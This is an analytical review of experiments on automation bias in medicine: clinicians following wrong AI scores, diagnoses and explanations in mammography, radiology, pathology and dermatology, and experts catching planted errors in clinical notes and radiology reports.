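Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham compared the two kinds of error in an eye-tracking experiment that AuntMinnie reported in July 2026. Ten mammography readers viewed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It put false marks on 14 normal mammograms and left six unmarked.

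For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from roughly ten cancers to five or six. The same people read the same images both times, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the drop. Practice probably doesn't explain it either, since it should have made the readers better in the second round.

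False marks had the opposite effect from the one expected from automation bias. On the normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. They still recalled most of these women for further tests.

The scores beside the marks may explain why. In one normal case, the AI marked three regions but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured readers that an area they had already noticed was probably harmless.

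Both results could also have arisen because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower their sensitivity and raise their specificity. Their recall rate for falsely marked normal cases fell by about 0.5 units on the scale used in signal detection theory. The same shift would have reduced sensitivity for the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, but the observed sensitivity was 39%. This is a rough calculation from medians, and the false marks may have kept recalls up. A general change in caution could therefore account for some or even most of the drop. Comparing the readers' sensitivity for the 26 marked cancers in the two rounds would help to settle this.

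The eye-tracking data modestly support the idea that the readers searched less carefully. When they viewed cancers that the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. AuntMinnie also reports that each fixation was slightly shorter in these cases, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. However, *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the experiment, attributes the same figures to cases with false marks. Either way, the change is tiny compared with the drop in sensitivity.

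Reading times show more clearly that marks attract attention. The median was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists who agreed with an AI score that was too high took 113 seconds on average, while those who agreed with one that was too low took 75. Radiologists may look for whatever caused a high score and stop searching early when the score is low. The cases differed, though, so the scores alone may not explain the times.

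Visible errors can still mislead radiologists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists decide which patients needed a follow-up CT scan after a chest X-ray. When the supposed AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the radiologists' false alarm rate rose from 51% to 86%. When it wrongly reported no abnormality, their miss rate rose from about 3% to 33%. The Nottingham readers, by contrast, raised fewer false alarms with the AI.

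The difference may come from how the AI presented its findings. Labeling an X-ray abnormal gives the radiologist a conclusion, whereas a mark with a suspicion score of 10% mostly shows where to look.

Chen's group recommends that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. A vendor could lower the score at which the tool displays a mark, so that it marks some cancers it would otherwise miss. But each additional mark takes time to check, and the researchers warn against simply adding more. A reader who sees marks on almost every image may also stop taking them seriously.

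### Heatmaps and other explanations

The third phase in Milan tested whether radiologists would catch more wrong scores if they could see what the AI had relied on. Pesapane and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. When radiologists saw a wrong score before giving their own answer, they followed it 17.8% of the time with these heatmaps, down from 36.1% without them. When they answered first, they changed their answer towards a wrong score 17.2% of the time, down from 33.9%. The least experienced pair benefited most, following wrong scores that they saw first 20.0% of the time, down from 41.7%.

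In the researchers' adjusted models, the odds of following the AI's wrong score were 44% lower with heatmaps, whereas the raw counts imply a reduction of about 62%. The adjusted figure would still be a substantial benefit if the heatmaps caused it.

The order of the phases makes that uncertain. The radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, once with an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases. A month's break would dull their memory of particular images, but they could easily remember that the AI often disagreed with them. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases also rose, from 86.2% in the unaided phase to 90.1% with the heatmaps, which could be another effect of practice. If half of the radiologists had used the heatmaps in the second phase and the other half in the third, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of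 the order.

The heatmaps may also have given the radiologists a clue that a real AI error would not. Pesapane and colleagues altered the AI's scores, but Grad-CAM generates its heatmaps from the underlying network. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a radiologist could have seen a bright patch over a suspicious mass beside a score lowered from 4 to 3. This mismatch could have exposed the error, much as contradictory explanations made lay people more suspicious of a language model's answers. When an AI makes its own mistake, the score and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

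Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning radiologists to work with or without heatmaps, and found no significant difference in errors. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, so they had not ignored them. But a senior radiologist had drawn these maps by hand to mark the area most likely to look diseased, so they did not show how an AI had reached its score. Each group also had only about 13 radiologists, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

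The radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* also had a heatmap, which they could switch on and off in the interface shown by AuntMinnie. They still followed much of the wrong advice. The experiment had no comparison group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without one.

In a larger study of chest X-rays, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), physicians were much less accurate when the AI was wrong. The study tested 220 physicians, including many radiologists, and compared local explanations, which highlight part of the patient's image, with global ones, which refer to similar images from other patients. When the AI was right, the physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global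 ones.

The physicians also accepted the AI's advice faster when it came with a local explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. This may be because a highlighted area gives people something definite to confirm. If an AI mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia and highlights it, a physician who looks there will find a real shadow, but still has to judge what it means.

The evidence from Milan is therefore a weak basis for relying on heatmaps. Heatmaps can help when they show a mismatch between the AI's conclusion and the image, for example by highlighting a skin fold when the report describes a tumour. They are less likely to help when the AI has identified the right area but misclassified it. They may be least useful when the AI has missed a cancer, because an area that contributed nothing to the output stays uncoloured. Pesapane and colleagues found that, even with heatmaps, wrong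 scores misled the radiologists in more than one in six altered cases, and they suggest that some readers misinterpreted the patterns.

### Why the figures from pathology are lower

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, and the paper reports an automation bias rate of only about 7%.

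The 7% covers cases in which an expert was right alone but gave a wrong answer with the AI when the AI was wrong. It leaves out errors the expert would have made anyway. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, used the same kind of measure and found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

Much of the gap between these figures and the roughly 35% from Milan may come from different denominators. Altered scores misled the Milan radiologists in 126 readings during the phase without heatmaps. The table shows these mistakes as a share of different totals and adds a hypothetical case with a more accurate AI.

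| How the rate is calculated | Misled readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings with an altered score | 126 of 360 | 35% |
| Share of all readings with the AI | 126 of 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Share of all readings, if the AI were wrong in 3% of cases instead of 30% | about 13 of 1,200 | about 1% |

The last row assumes that radiologists would follow wrong scores just as often when they were rarer. They might follow them more often, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Even so, a harm rate of 1% of all readings could mean that radiologists followed one-third or more of the wrong scores. A hospital needs the rate across all readings to estimate how many patients are affected, and the rate among wrong outputs to judge whether its pathologists can catch the AI's errors.

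The pathology task also allowed people to be influenced without changing from right to wrong. Researchers often measure this pull with the weight of advice:

- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway towards the AI's figure. If the true figure is 40% and the study counts anything within ten points as correct, the final estimate still counts as correct and adds nothing to the automation bias rate. With BI-RADS, however, moving a correct answer by one category makes it wrong.

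Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, even though the study's automation bias rate was only 7%. Time pressure did not make the experts' reversals more frequent, but it made their final estimates in those cases less accurate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

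Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested an AI system whose errors were its own rather than planted by researchers. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without the AI, four weeks apart. Across 5,264 matched pairs of readings, their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. They also worked faster and agreed with each other more when they used it.

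The average gain is not enough to tell how often the AI misled the pathologists. An improvement of 8.5 points means that about 450 more readings changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. That could be 460 improvements and 10 new mistakes, or 700 improvements and 250 new mistakes. Greater agreement is also ambiguous, because it rises whether the AI leads pathologists to the correct diagnosis or to the same wrong one. The rise in accuracy suggests that shared correct diagnoses added much more to agreement than shared mistakes did.

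Natural errors also tend to produce lower rates of harm than planted ones. A researcher can plant a wrong score on a mammogram that almost any radiologist would read correctly, so nearly everyone who follows it gives up a right answer. A well-trained AI is more likely to fail on a difficult case, which the pathologist might have got wrong anyway. If the pathologist would have made the same mistake without the AI, it doesn't count as harm from the AI, even if the pathologist accepted the advice without looking closely. A low rate of harm therefore doesn't prove that the pathologists were good at catching errors.

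Large trials in real screening programmes show that care can improve even with this kind of deference. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women without lowering specificity. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. Sánchez considers this much stronger evidence than the experiments on wrong advice, which were smaller or had weaker designs.

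The two sets of results are compatible because an AI can help with most cancers and make a few harder to find. Suppose it marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists find 90% of the marked cancers instead of the 80% they would find alone. Suppose also that the share they find of the ten unmarked cancers falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in the Nottingham experiment. With the AI, they would find about 85 of the 100 cancers instead of 79, but only about four of the ten unmarked ones instead of seven.

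## Trials of physicians given wrong advice

A BI-RADS score gives a radiologist only a category to accept or reject, while a language model gives a physician a diagnosis and the findings that seem to support it. Its wrong answers can therefore be well argued. Two prominent studies seem to contradict each other on how such advice affects physicians. In one, physicians with training in AI did much worse when researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. In the other, wrong advice misled lay people but barely changed physicians' accuracy.

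### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the first study, a randomised trial of 44 physicians, in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They published it in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

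Half of the physicians received six error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The scores covered the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
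|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the right-hand group came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group did, they scored about 62% on the flawed cases, 29 points below the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. If the whole effect came from those who consulted it, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 41 points compared with right advice. The true figure could be lower if physicians who noticed an error then distrusted the sound recommendations too.

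The comparison group received correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of helpful advice. The trial had no group without AI, so these two effects can't be separated. If the physicians would have got 76% of the three flawed cases right on their own, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14, so harm accounts for only about half of the gap. If they would have got 62% right, wrong advice did no harm. If they would have got 88% right, harm accounts for nearly all of the gap.

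Other research is mixed on how much physicians gain from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with a similar scoring system, in which 50 physicians trained in family, internal or emergency medicine worked with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. If correct advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, most of the gap in that trial is harm from wrong advice. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites newer work suggesting that physicians benefit more when they also receive AI training, as all 44 physicians in Pakistan had.

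An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) gives clearer evidence of harm because it measured clinicians against a baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell below that baseline, to 61.7%, when an AI's predictions were systematically biased. Losing good advice cannot explain a fall below the baseline. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

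Neither experiment tested whether the errors misled physicians because they were plausible. Qazi and colleagues did not present the same wrong diagnoses in clumsy prose or plant absurd ones for comparison, although NEJM Clinician describes the risk to physicians as a "fluency trap". The concern that fluent language makes automation bias more likely is reasonable, but none of the studies in Sánchez's review of the wider literature tested it directly.

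The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because all the physicians took it. They might have done even worse without it. But the result does show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken such a course.

### Wrong advice from an AI and from a colleague

In a published reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect resembles what happens when a human colleague gives a physician wrong information, and that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong remedy.

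An experiment with many planted errors can make general distrust of AI look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases, a physician working alone is right in 75%, and their errors are independent. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she is right 95% of the time. If she uses her own judgement instead in a random fifth of cases, she is right 91% of the time. But if the AI is wrong in half of the cases, as it was for one group in Pakistan, the same habit raises her accuracy from 50% to 55%.

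Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) seem to agree that physicians need to be selective. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, they define the goal as physicians matching their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation.

The best evidence on how physicians treat advice from an AI compared with advice from a colleague comes from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in doing so. Each case came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant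 received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, yet they relied on it just as much. Surveying radiologists about their trust in AI could therefore mislead a hospital about how they use it.

Whether the advice was right mattered far more. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the shares of physicians who were correct on both, one or neither of the cases with wrong advice, and from the reported gaps in accuracy between cases with right and wrong advice.

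| Physicians | Right advice | Wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 75% | 38% | 38 points |

Like the trial in Pakistan, this experiment had no group without advice, so the differences again combine harm with lost help.

Gaube and colleagues emphasize how much individuals varied. About 28% of the radiologists got both of the cases with wrong advice wrong, and another 28% got both right. Chance could produce nearly the same result. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right. The split is therefore weak evidence that radiologists fall into two types, one susceptible and one critical. Two cases per person are too few to identify who is susceptible, and none of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted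 it.

Physicians' tendency to accept suggestions also isn't specific to language models. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, cites research in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The order of correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference, so an early mistake did not make the physicians more cautious. In the target-detection experiments, by contrast, people did become more cautious when their aid failed on easy trials.

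But real colleagues provide cues that a written suggestion lacks. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI systems that are confidently wrong. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually comes with signs, such as a missed examination or an uncertain voice. Gaube and colleagues removed such cues by presenting both kinds of advice in the same form. Their result shows that physicians do not discount a wrong suggestion merely because it is labelled as AI, but not that an AI's errors are as easy to catch as those of a colleague who hesitates and can answer questions.

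### Fluent explanations in dermatology

A study published in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026 seems to contradict the trial in Pakistan. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs.

In the first, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model, GPT-4V.

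The other AI made the diagnosis, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain it from the image, whether it was right or wrong. One explanation supported a false diagnosis of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of a mole did not match. The halves did differ, but the mole was harmless. Explanations like this rarely included invented features, but they often relied on ambiguous ones.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
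|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Accuracy fell by 14.6 points even when people saw no explanation, so the fluent but wrong explanation accounts for only about 6.5 points of the roughly 21% fall. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, attributes the whole fall to the explanation. The 6.5-point difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the researchers found that whether the AI was right affected people's accuracy significantly more when they read the language model's explanations than when they saw only its prediction.

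The experiment included people who saw only the AI's prediction, so it can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. The earlier test of ChatGPT's explanations with crowdworkers had no such group. If the changes in the table stayed the same at other error rates, fluent explanations would improve lay people's overall accuracy more than the prediction alone would, as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

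Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, which offers a rough test of plausibility. In the researchers' statistical model, wrong predictions lowered lay people's performance by about the same amount whether the dermatologists had rated the language model's explanation as good or poor, with estimates differing by only about one point. Lay people apparently could not see the faults that dermatologists saw, so weak explanations could still persuade them.

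The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. They had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and using AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever form of explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to expertise. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a lay person may use its explanation to form an initial opinion.

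The physicians' low starting point makes this hard to establish. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by making people abandon right answers, and these physicians had few to abandon. For example, a physician who mistakes a Lyme disease rash for eczema, then switches to psoriasis because the AI suggests it, has followed wrong advice without becoming less accurate. Even if all 153 physicians had adopted every wrong suggestion, their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11.5 points, assuming the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. The lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much more.

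Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. On a hard task, that also describes many people who ignore the AI. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each image, and two or three images with wrong advice, would have about a 74% chance of being classed as deferential without ever following the AI. The finding that deferential physicians were less accurate on their own has the same weakness, since less accurate people are more likely to meet the definition. A follow rate, which counts how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, would have avoided this problem.

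The physicians' gains suggest general caution about the AI's advice as much as an ability to spot its mistakes. Assuming that wrong advice did not change their accuracy, their first choice was right in only about 40% of the cases where the AI gave the correct diagnosis. Their top-three accuracy rose much more, from 16.1% to about 60%, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third. They may have done the same with wrong suggestions, which would not affect the accuracy of their first choice. In a clinic, a wrong diagnosis in second place could still lead to an unnecessary test.

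### How much protection expertise gives

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so that task difficulty could not explain differences between the two groups. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and also about seven points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. Both differences were statistically significant. They suggest that expertise protects against deference, though the measure again doesn't separate deference from inability. The students can't be placed precisely between the physicians and the lay people, because the lay people did a different and much easier task.

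The chest X-ray experiment gives less support to the idea. Radiologists outperformed the other physicians by about 12 points when the advice was wrong and by about 15 points when it was right. Expertise raised their overall performance but didn't make them noticeably better at resisting errors. More experienced mammogram readers did resist wrong scores better in some of the earlier experiments.

Radiologists were better than the other physicians at sensing when advice was wrong. They rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. But when the advice was wrong, radiologists still got about half of the cases wrong. A reviewer can doubt a suggestion without knowing the right answer, and that doubt might lead them to ask a colleague if the workflow allowed it.

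In dermatology, language-model explanations may have helped physicians recognize when to doubt their own answers. Without AI, the physicians' confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). With the explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. For lay people, wrong advice with these explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. A physician who is unsure of a wrong answer can refer the patient to a specialist, so a better sense of when to be confident could prevent harm even when accuracy stays the same.

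But the explanations didn't make the physicians more accurate. The physicians gained about 26 points from the bare prediction and about 18 from the prediction with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations of the biased AI's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 61.7% to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement either.

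### When the AI speaks first

Columbia DBMI describes the order of advice as a weak point in physicians' resilience. Xu and colleagues asked some participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and showed others the answer from the start. Among physicians who received language-model explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its answer first.

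This evidence is thin. The 153 physicians were divided between eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points represents three or four people. Order had no significant effect on physicians' deference in the adjusted analysis, and their final accuracy was about the same with either order.

Seeing the AI's advice first may still matter, since it gives people something to confirm. Gaube and colleagues, who always showed the advice with the image, suggest that the advice anchored physicians to a diagnosis and directed their attention to features that fitted it. They recommend studying advice that physicians receive only on request. But the physicians in Pakistan could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and its errors still affected them. In Milan, answering before seeing the AI's advice barely reduced how often radiologists moved to a wrong score.

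### Why the results differ

The physicians' starting accuracy explains the conflict between these studies better than their expertise does. Lay people who could usually recognise melanoma became less accurate when the AI was wrong, as did the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan did well with correct advice and much worse with wrong advice. The exception is the primary care physicians, who were rarely right to begin with. Their results fit both strong resistance to wrong advice and frequent acceptance of it.

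Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions that they get right about 70% of the time. If their accuracy still held steady when the AI was wrong, expertise would be the likely reason. If it fell by 20 points, the earlier result would mostly reflect the task's difficulty.

Letting physicians check an answer against the case helps less than one might expect. The physicians in Pakistan had the full text of each case, and the radiologists had the X-ray and tools to magnify it and adjust its contrast. Physicians also need a reason to check and some idea of where to look. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice was particularly harmful in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. Another case remained fairly easy even with wrong advice.

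This is the closest these studies come to showing that some errors are harder to catch than others. It fits the selection argument that the errors that survive are those in reviewers' blind spots. But the cases differed in many ways, and physicians might have missed the same abnormalities without advice.

The dermatology physicians had much less to check the advice against. They saw a photograph without the patient's history and could not examine the skin or ask how long the rash had been there. In practice, that information might expose a wrong diagnosis, or make it more convincing if part of the history fit.

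A trial with real patients found no sign that physicians copied an AI's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA assisted patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and could do little better than guess. They found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between consultations with and without it. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but they don't show whether the physicians checked the chatbot's output carefully or paid it little attention. The comparison also did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

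None of these studies tested whether physicians would have rejected an obvious error more often. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a method that future trials could adapt. The researchers created faulty explanations for an AI's insulin doses by shuffling the patient's features and the weight given to each. Experts checked that none of these explanations matched a plausible but rare clinical situation, and the physicians who saw the explanations did not know they were faulty. A trial like the one in Pakistan could show one group of physicians a wrong diagnosis with a believable justification, show another group the same diagnosis with an absurd justification, and have a third group work without AI. It would measure how much harm wrong advice does and how much of that harm depends on the advice sounding right.

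## Proofreading experiments: experts looking for planted errors

In the advice trials, physicians had to weigh a wrong suggestion while solving a case. Proofreading experiments are simpler. Researchers give experts a finished report or note, tell them it may contain errors, and ask them to find any. The experts have no diagnosis to make and usually no reason to treat the text as AI advice, so deference to a machine can't explain much of what they miss. Their catch rate shows roughly how well people can find errors when checking is their only task.

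Reviewers in a hospital would probably do worse than those in these experiments, because they are busier and errors are rarer. In many of the experiments, about half of the texts contain an error. But most of the experiments also make errors harder to catch, because they show reviewers only the text. A radiologist who reads "right pleural effusion" without seeing the X-ray can notice that the side is wrong only if another sentence says "left".

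A reviewer can also pay full attention and still not know where to look. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists checked an AI's answers about papers they had written themselves. They readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers, but seemed to overlook subtle fabrications and citation errors until the researchers showed them a list of 20 error patterns. The study had no comparison group, so a second look might have helped even without the list.

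### How researchers build believable errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each with one error or none. The errors concern the diagnosis, the next step in managing the patient, the treatment, the drug, or the organism causing an infection. Most of the texts come from medical board exams. To plant an error in these, annotators took a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question and wrote it into the patient's story as if a doctor had decided on it. Exam writers choose wrong answers that will tempt candidates, so this method relies on their judgement of what is plausible.

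For the other texts, medical students altered real hospital notes by replacing a medical term with a similar one. Each of these errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader had a fair chance of catching it.

In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automated the planting of errors in chest X-ray reports. They drew up 12 types of error with three radiologists and had GPT-4o insert three errors into each report. Some types depend on context, so the program changes the reported position of a medical device only if the report mentions one. The instructions also keep many of the changes modest, such as changing "mild" to "moderate" or a measurement of 4.9 cm to 5.8 cm.

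Rao and colleagues define a plausible error as one that a person or an AI model could realistically make. This includes obvious mistakes. In one of their examples, a report reads "There is know focal consolidation" and then repeats a whole sentence. A tired radiologist using dictation software could easily make these errors, but any reader would notice them without seeing the X-ray.

In another of their examples, the original report described plaques on the lining of both lungs, and the program changed "bilateral" to "right" in both the findings and the conclusion. The two sections still agree, so only someone with the X-ray could catch the error. The program also added fluid around the left lung to the same report's conclusion, but the findings still listed none, so a proofreader can spot that error from the text alone. Catching an error may therefore depend as much on how consistently it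 appears in the report as on its type.

Planting errors automatically doesn't always work. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write reports with specified errors, and two reviewers checked a sample. They agreed that the intended error was present in 95% of the reports meant to confuse left and right, 83% of those meant to contain a transcription error, and 63% of those meant to contain a negation error, such as "no evidence of emphysema" after a description of emphysema. Without this check, a researcher could count an expert as missing an error that was never there.

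### Two doctors checking clinical notes

Ben Abacha and colleagues had two doctors check 569 of the notes in their test set. The doctors decided whether each note contained an error and, if so, pointed to the sentence and wrote a correction. The table shows how often they flagged a note that contained an error, and how often they also picked the right sentence.

| Type of error | Doctor 1: flagged the note | Doctor 1: found the sentence | Doctor 2: flagged the note | Doctor 2: found the sentence |
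|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Management | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| Drug | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Causal organism | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

No error type was clearly hardest for both doctors. Doctor 2's low figures on causal organisms come from very few notes, since the whole test set had only 18 errors of that type.

One doctor flagged about 81% of the notes with errors and the other about 71%, weighting each error type by how common it is in the test set. If about half of the notes they read were sound, as in the full test set, their overall accuracy implies that they also flagged roughly 22% and 28% of the sound notes, respectively. These false alarm rates are high. Some of the apparent catches were therefore luck, since a doctor who suspects many notes will flag some that do contain errors, but for the wrong reason.

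In one case, a 50-year-old woman had stomach pain, fatigue and mild anaemia. The original note referred her for an endoscopy, and the planted error replaced this with a stool test for hidden blood. Doctor 2 marked the note as correct. Doctor 1 flagged it for a different reason, which was that the woman had not had follow-up for an earlier cervical biopsy. A study that counted only flags would record Doctor 1 as having caught the planted error, although neither doctor had noticed it.

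The gap between flagging and locating errors was widest for Doctor 1 on the real hospital notes. This doctor correctly judged whether a note contained an error 76% of the time, but the figure fell to 42% when the doctor also had to identify the sentence. Doctor 2's figures were 77% and 71%, so the notes can't be the whole explanation. The way the students made these errors may have contributed, because when two statements conflict, a reader can tell that something is wrong without knowing which one is wrong.

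Two doctors are too few to establish how well physicians catch such errors. *MedErrBench* (2026), a later collection, also points out that research on medical error detection depends heavily on these notes, which are in one language and lack many types of error.

### Side, spelling and omission errors in radiology reports

Comparing different types of error in the same set of reports comes closer to isolating the effect of plausibility. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists 100 Chinese emergency reports. Half the reports were correct, and the researchers had planted 64 errors in the other half. The table groups the radiologists by experience, four to a group, and pools each group's results.

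| Type of error | Number planted | Residents | Attendings | Seniors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 18 | 57% | 75% | 88% | 73% |
| Spelling | 14 | 54% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Wrong word inserted | 8 | 41% | 59% | 88% | 63% |
| Omission | 12 | 44% | 67% | 75% | 62% |
| Other (such as dates and units) | 12 | 23% | 65% | 77% | 55% |

Even when paying full attention, the radiologists missed about a third of the errors. Seniors caught far more than residents. Both groups raised false alarms on about 4% of reports, so the seniors were better at recognising errors, not just more suspicious.

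The radiologists caught side errors most often, even though spelling mistakes are on the surface of the text. Spelling mistakes in Chinese can be harder to see than English typos because people often type Chinese by sound, so a slip can produce a real character that sounds the same as the right one and looks almost identical. Side errors can leave a clear contradiction, such as a bone fragment beside the left little finger in the findings and beside the right one in the conclusion. Radiologists may also check sides out of habit. To catch an omission, they have to notice that something is missing.

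The ranking of error types is fragile. There were fewer than 20 errors of each type, and one group of six radiologists caught 61% of the side errors while the other group of six caught 85%. That difference is bigger than any between the types.

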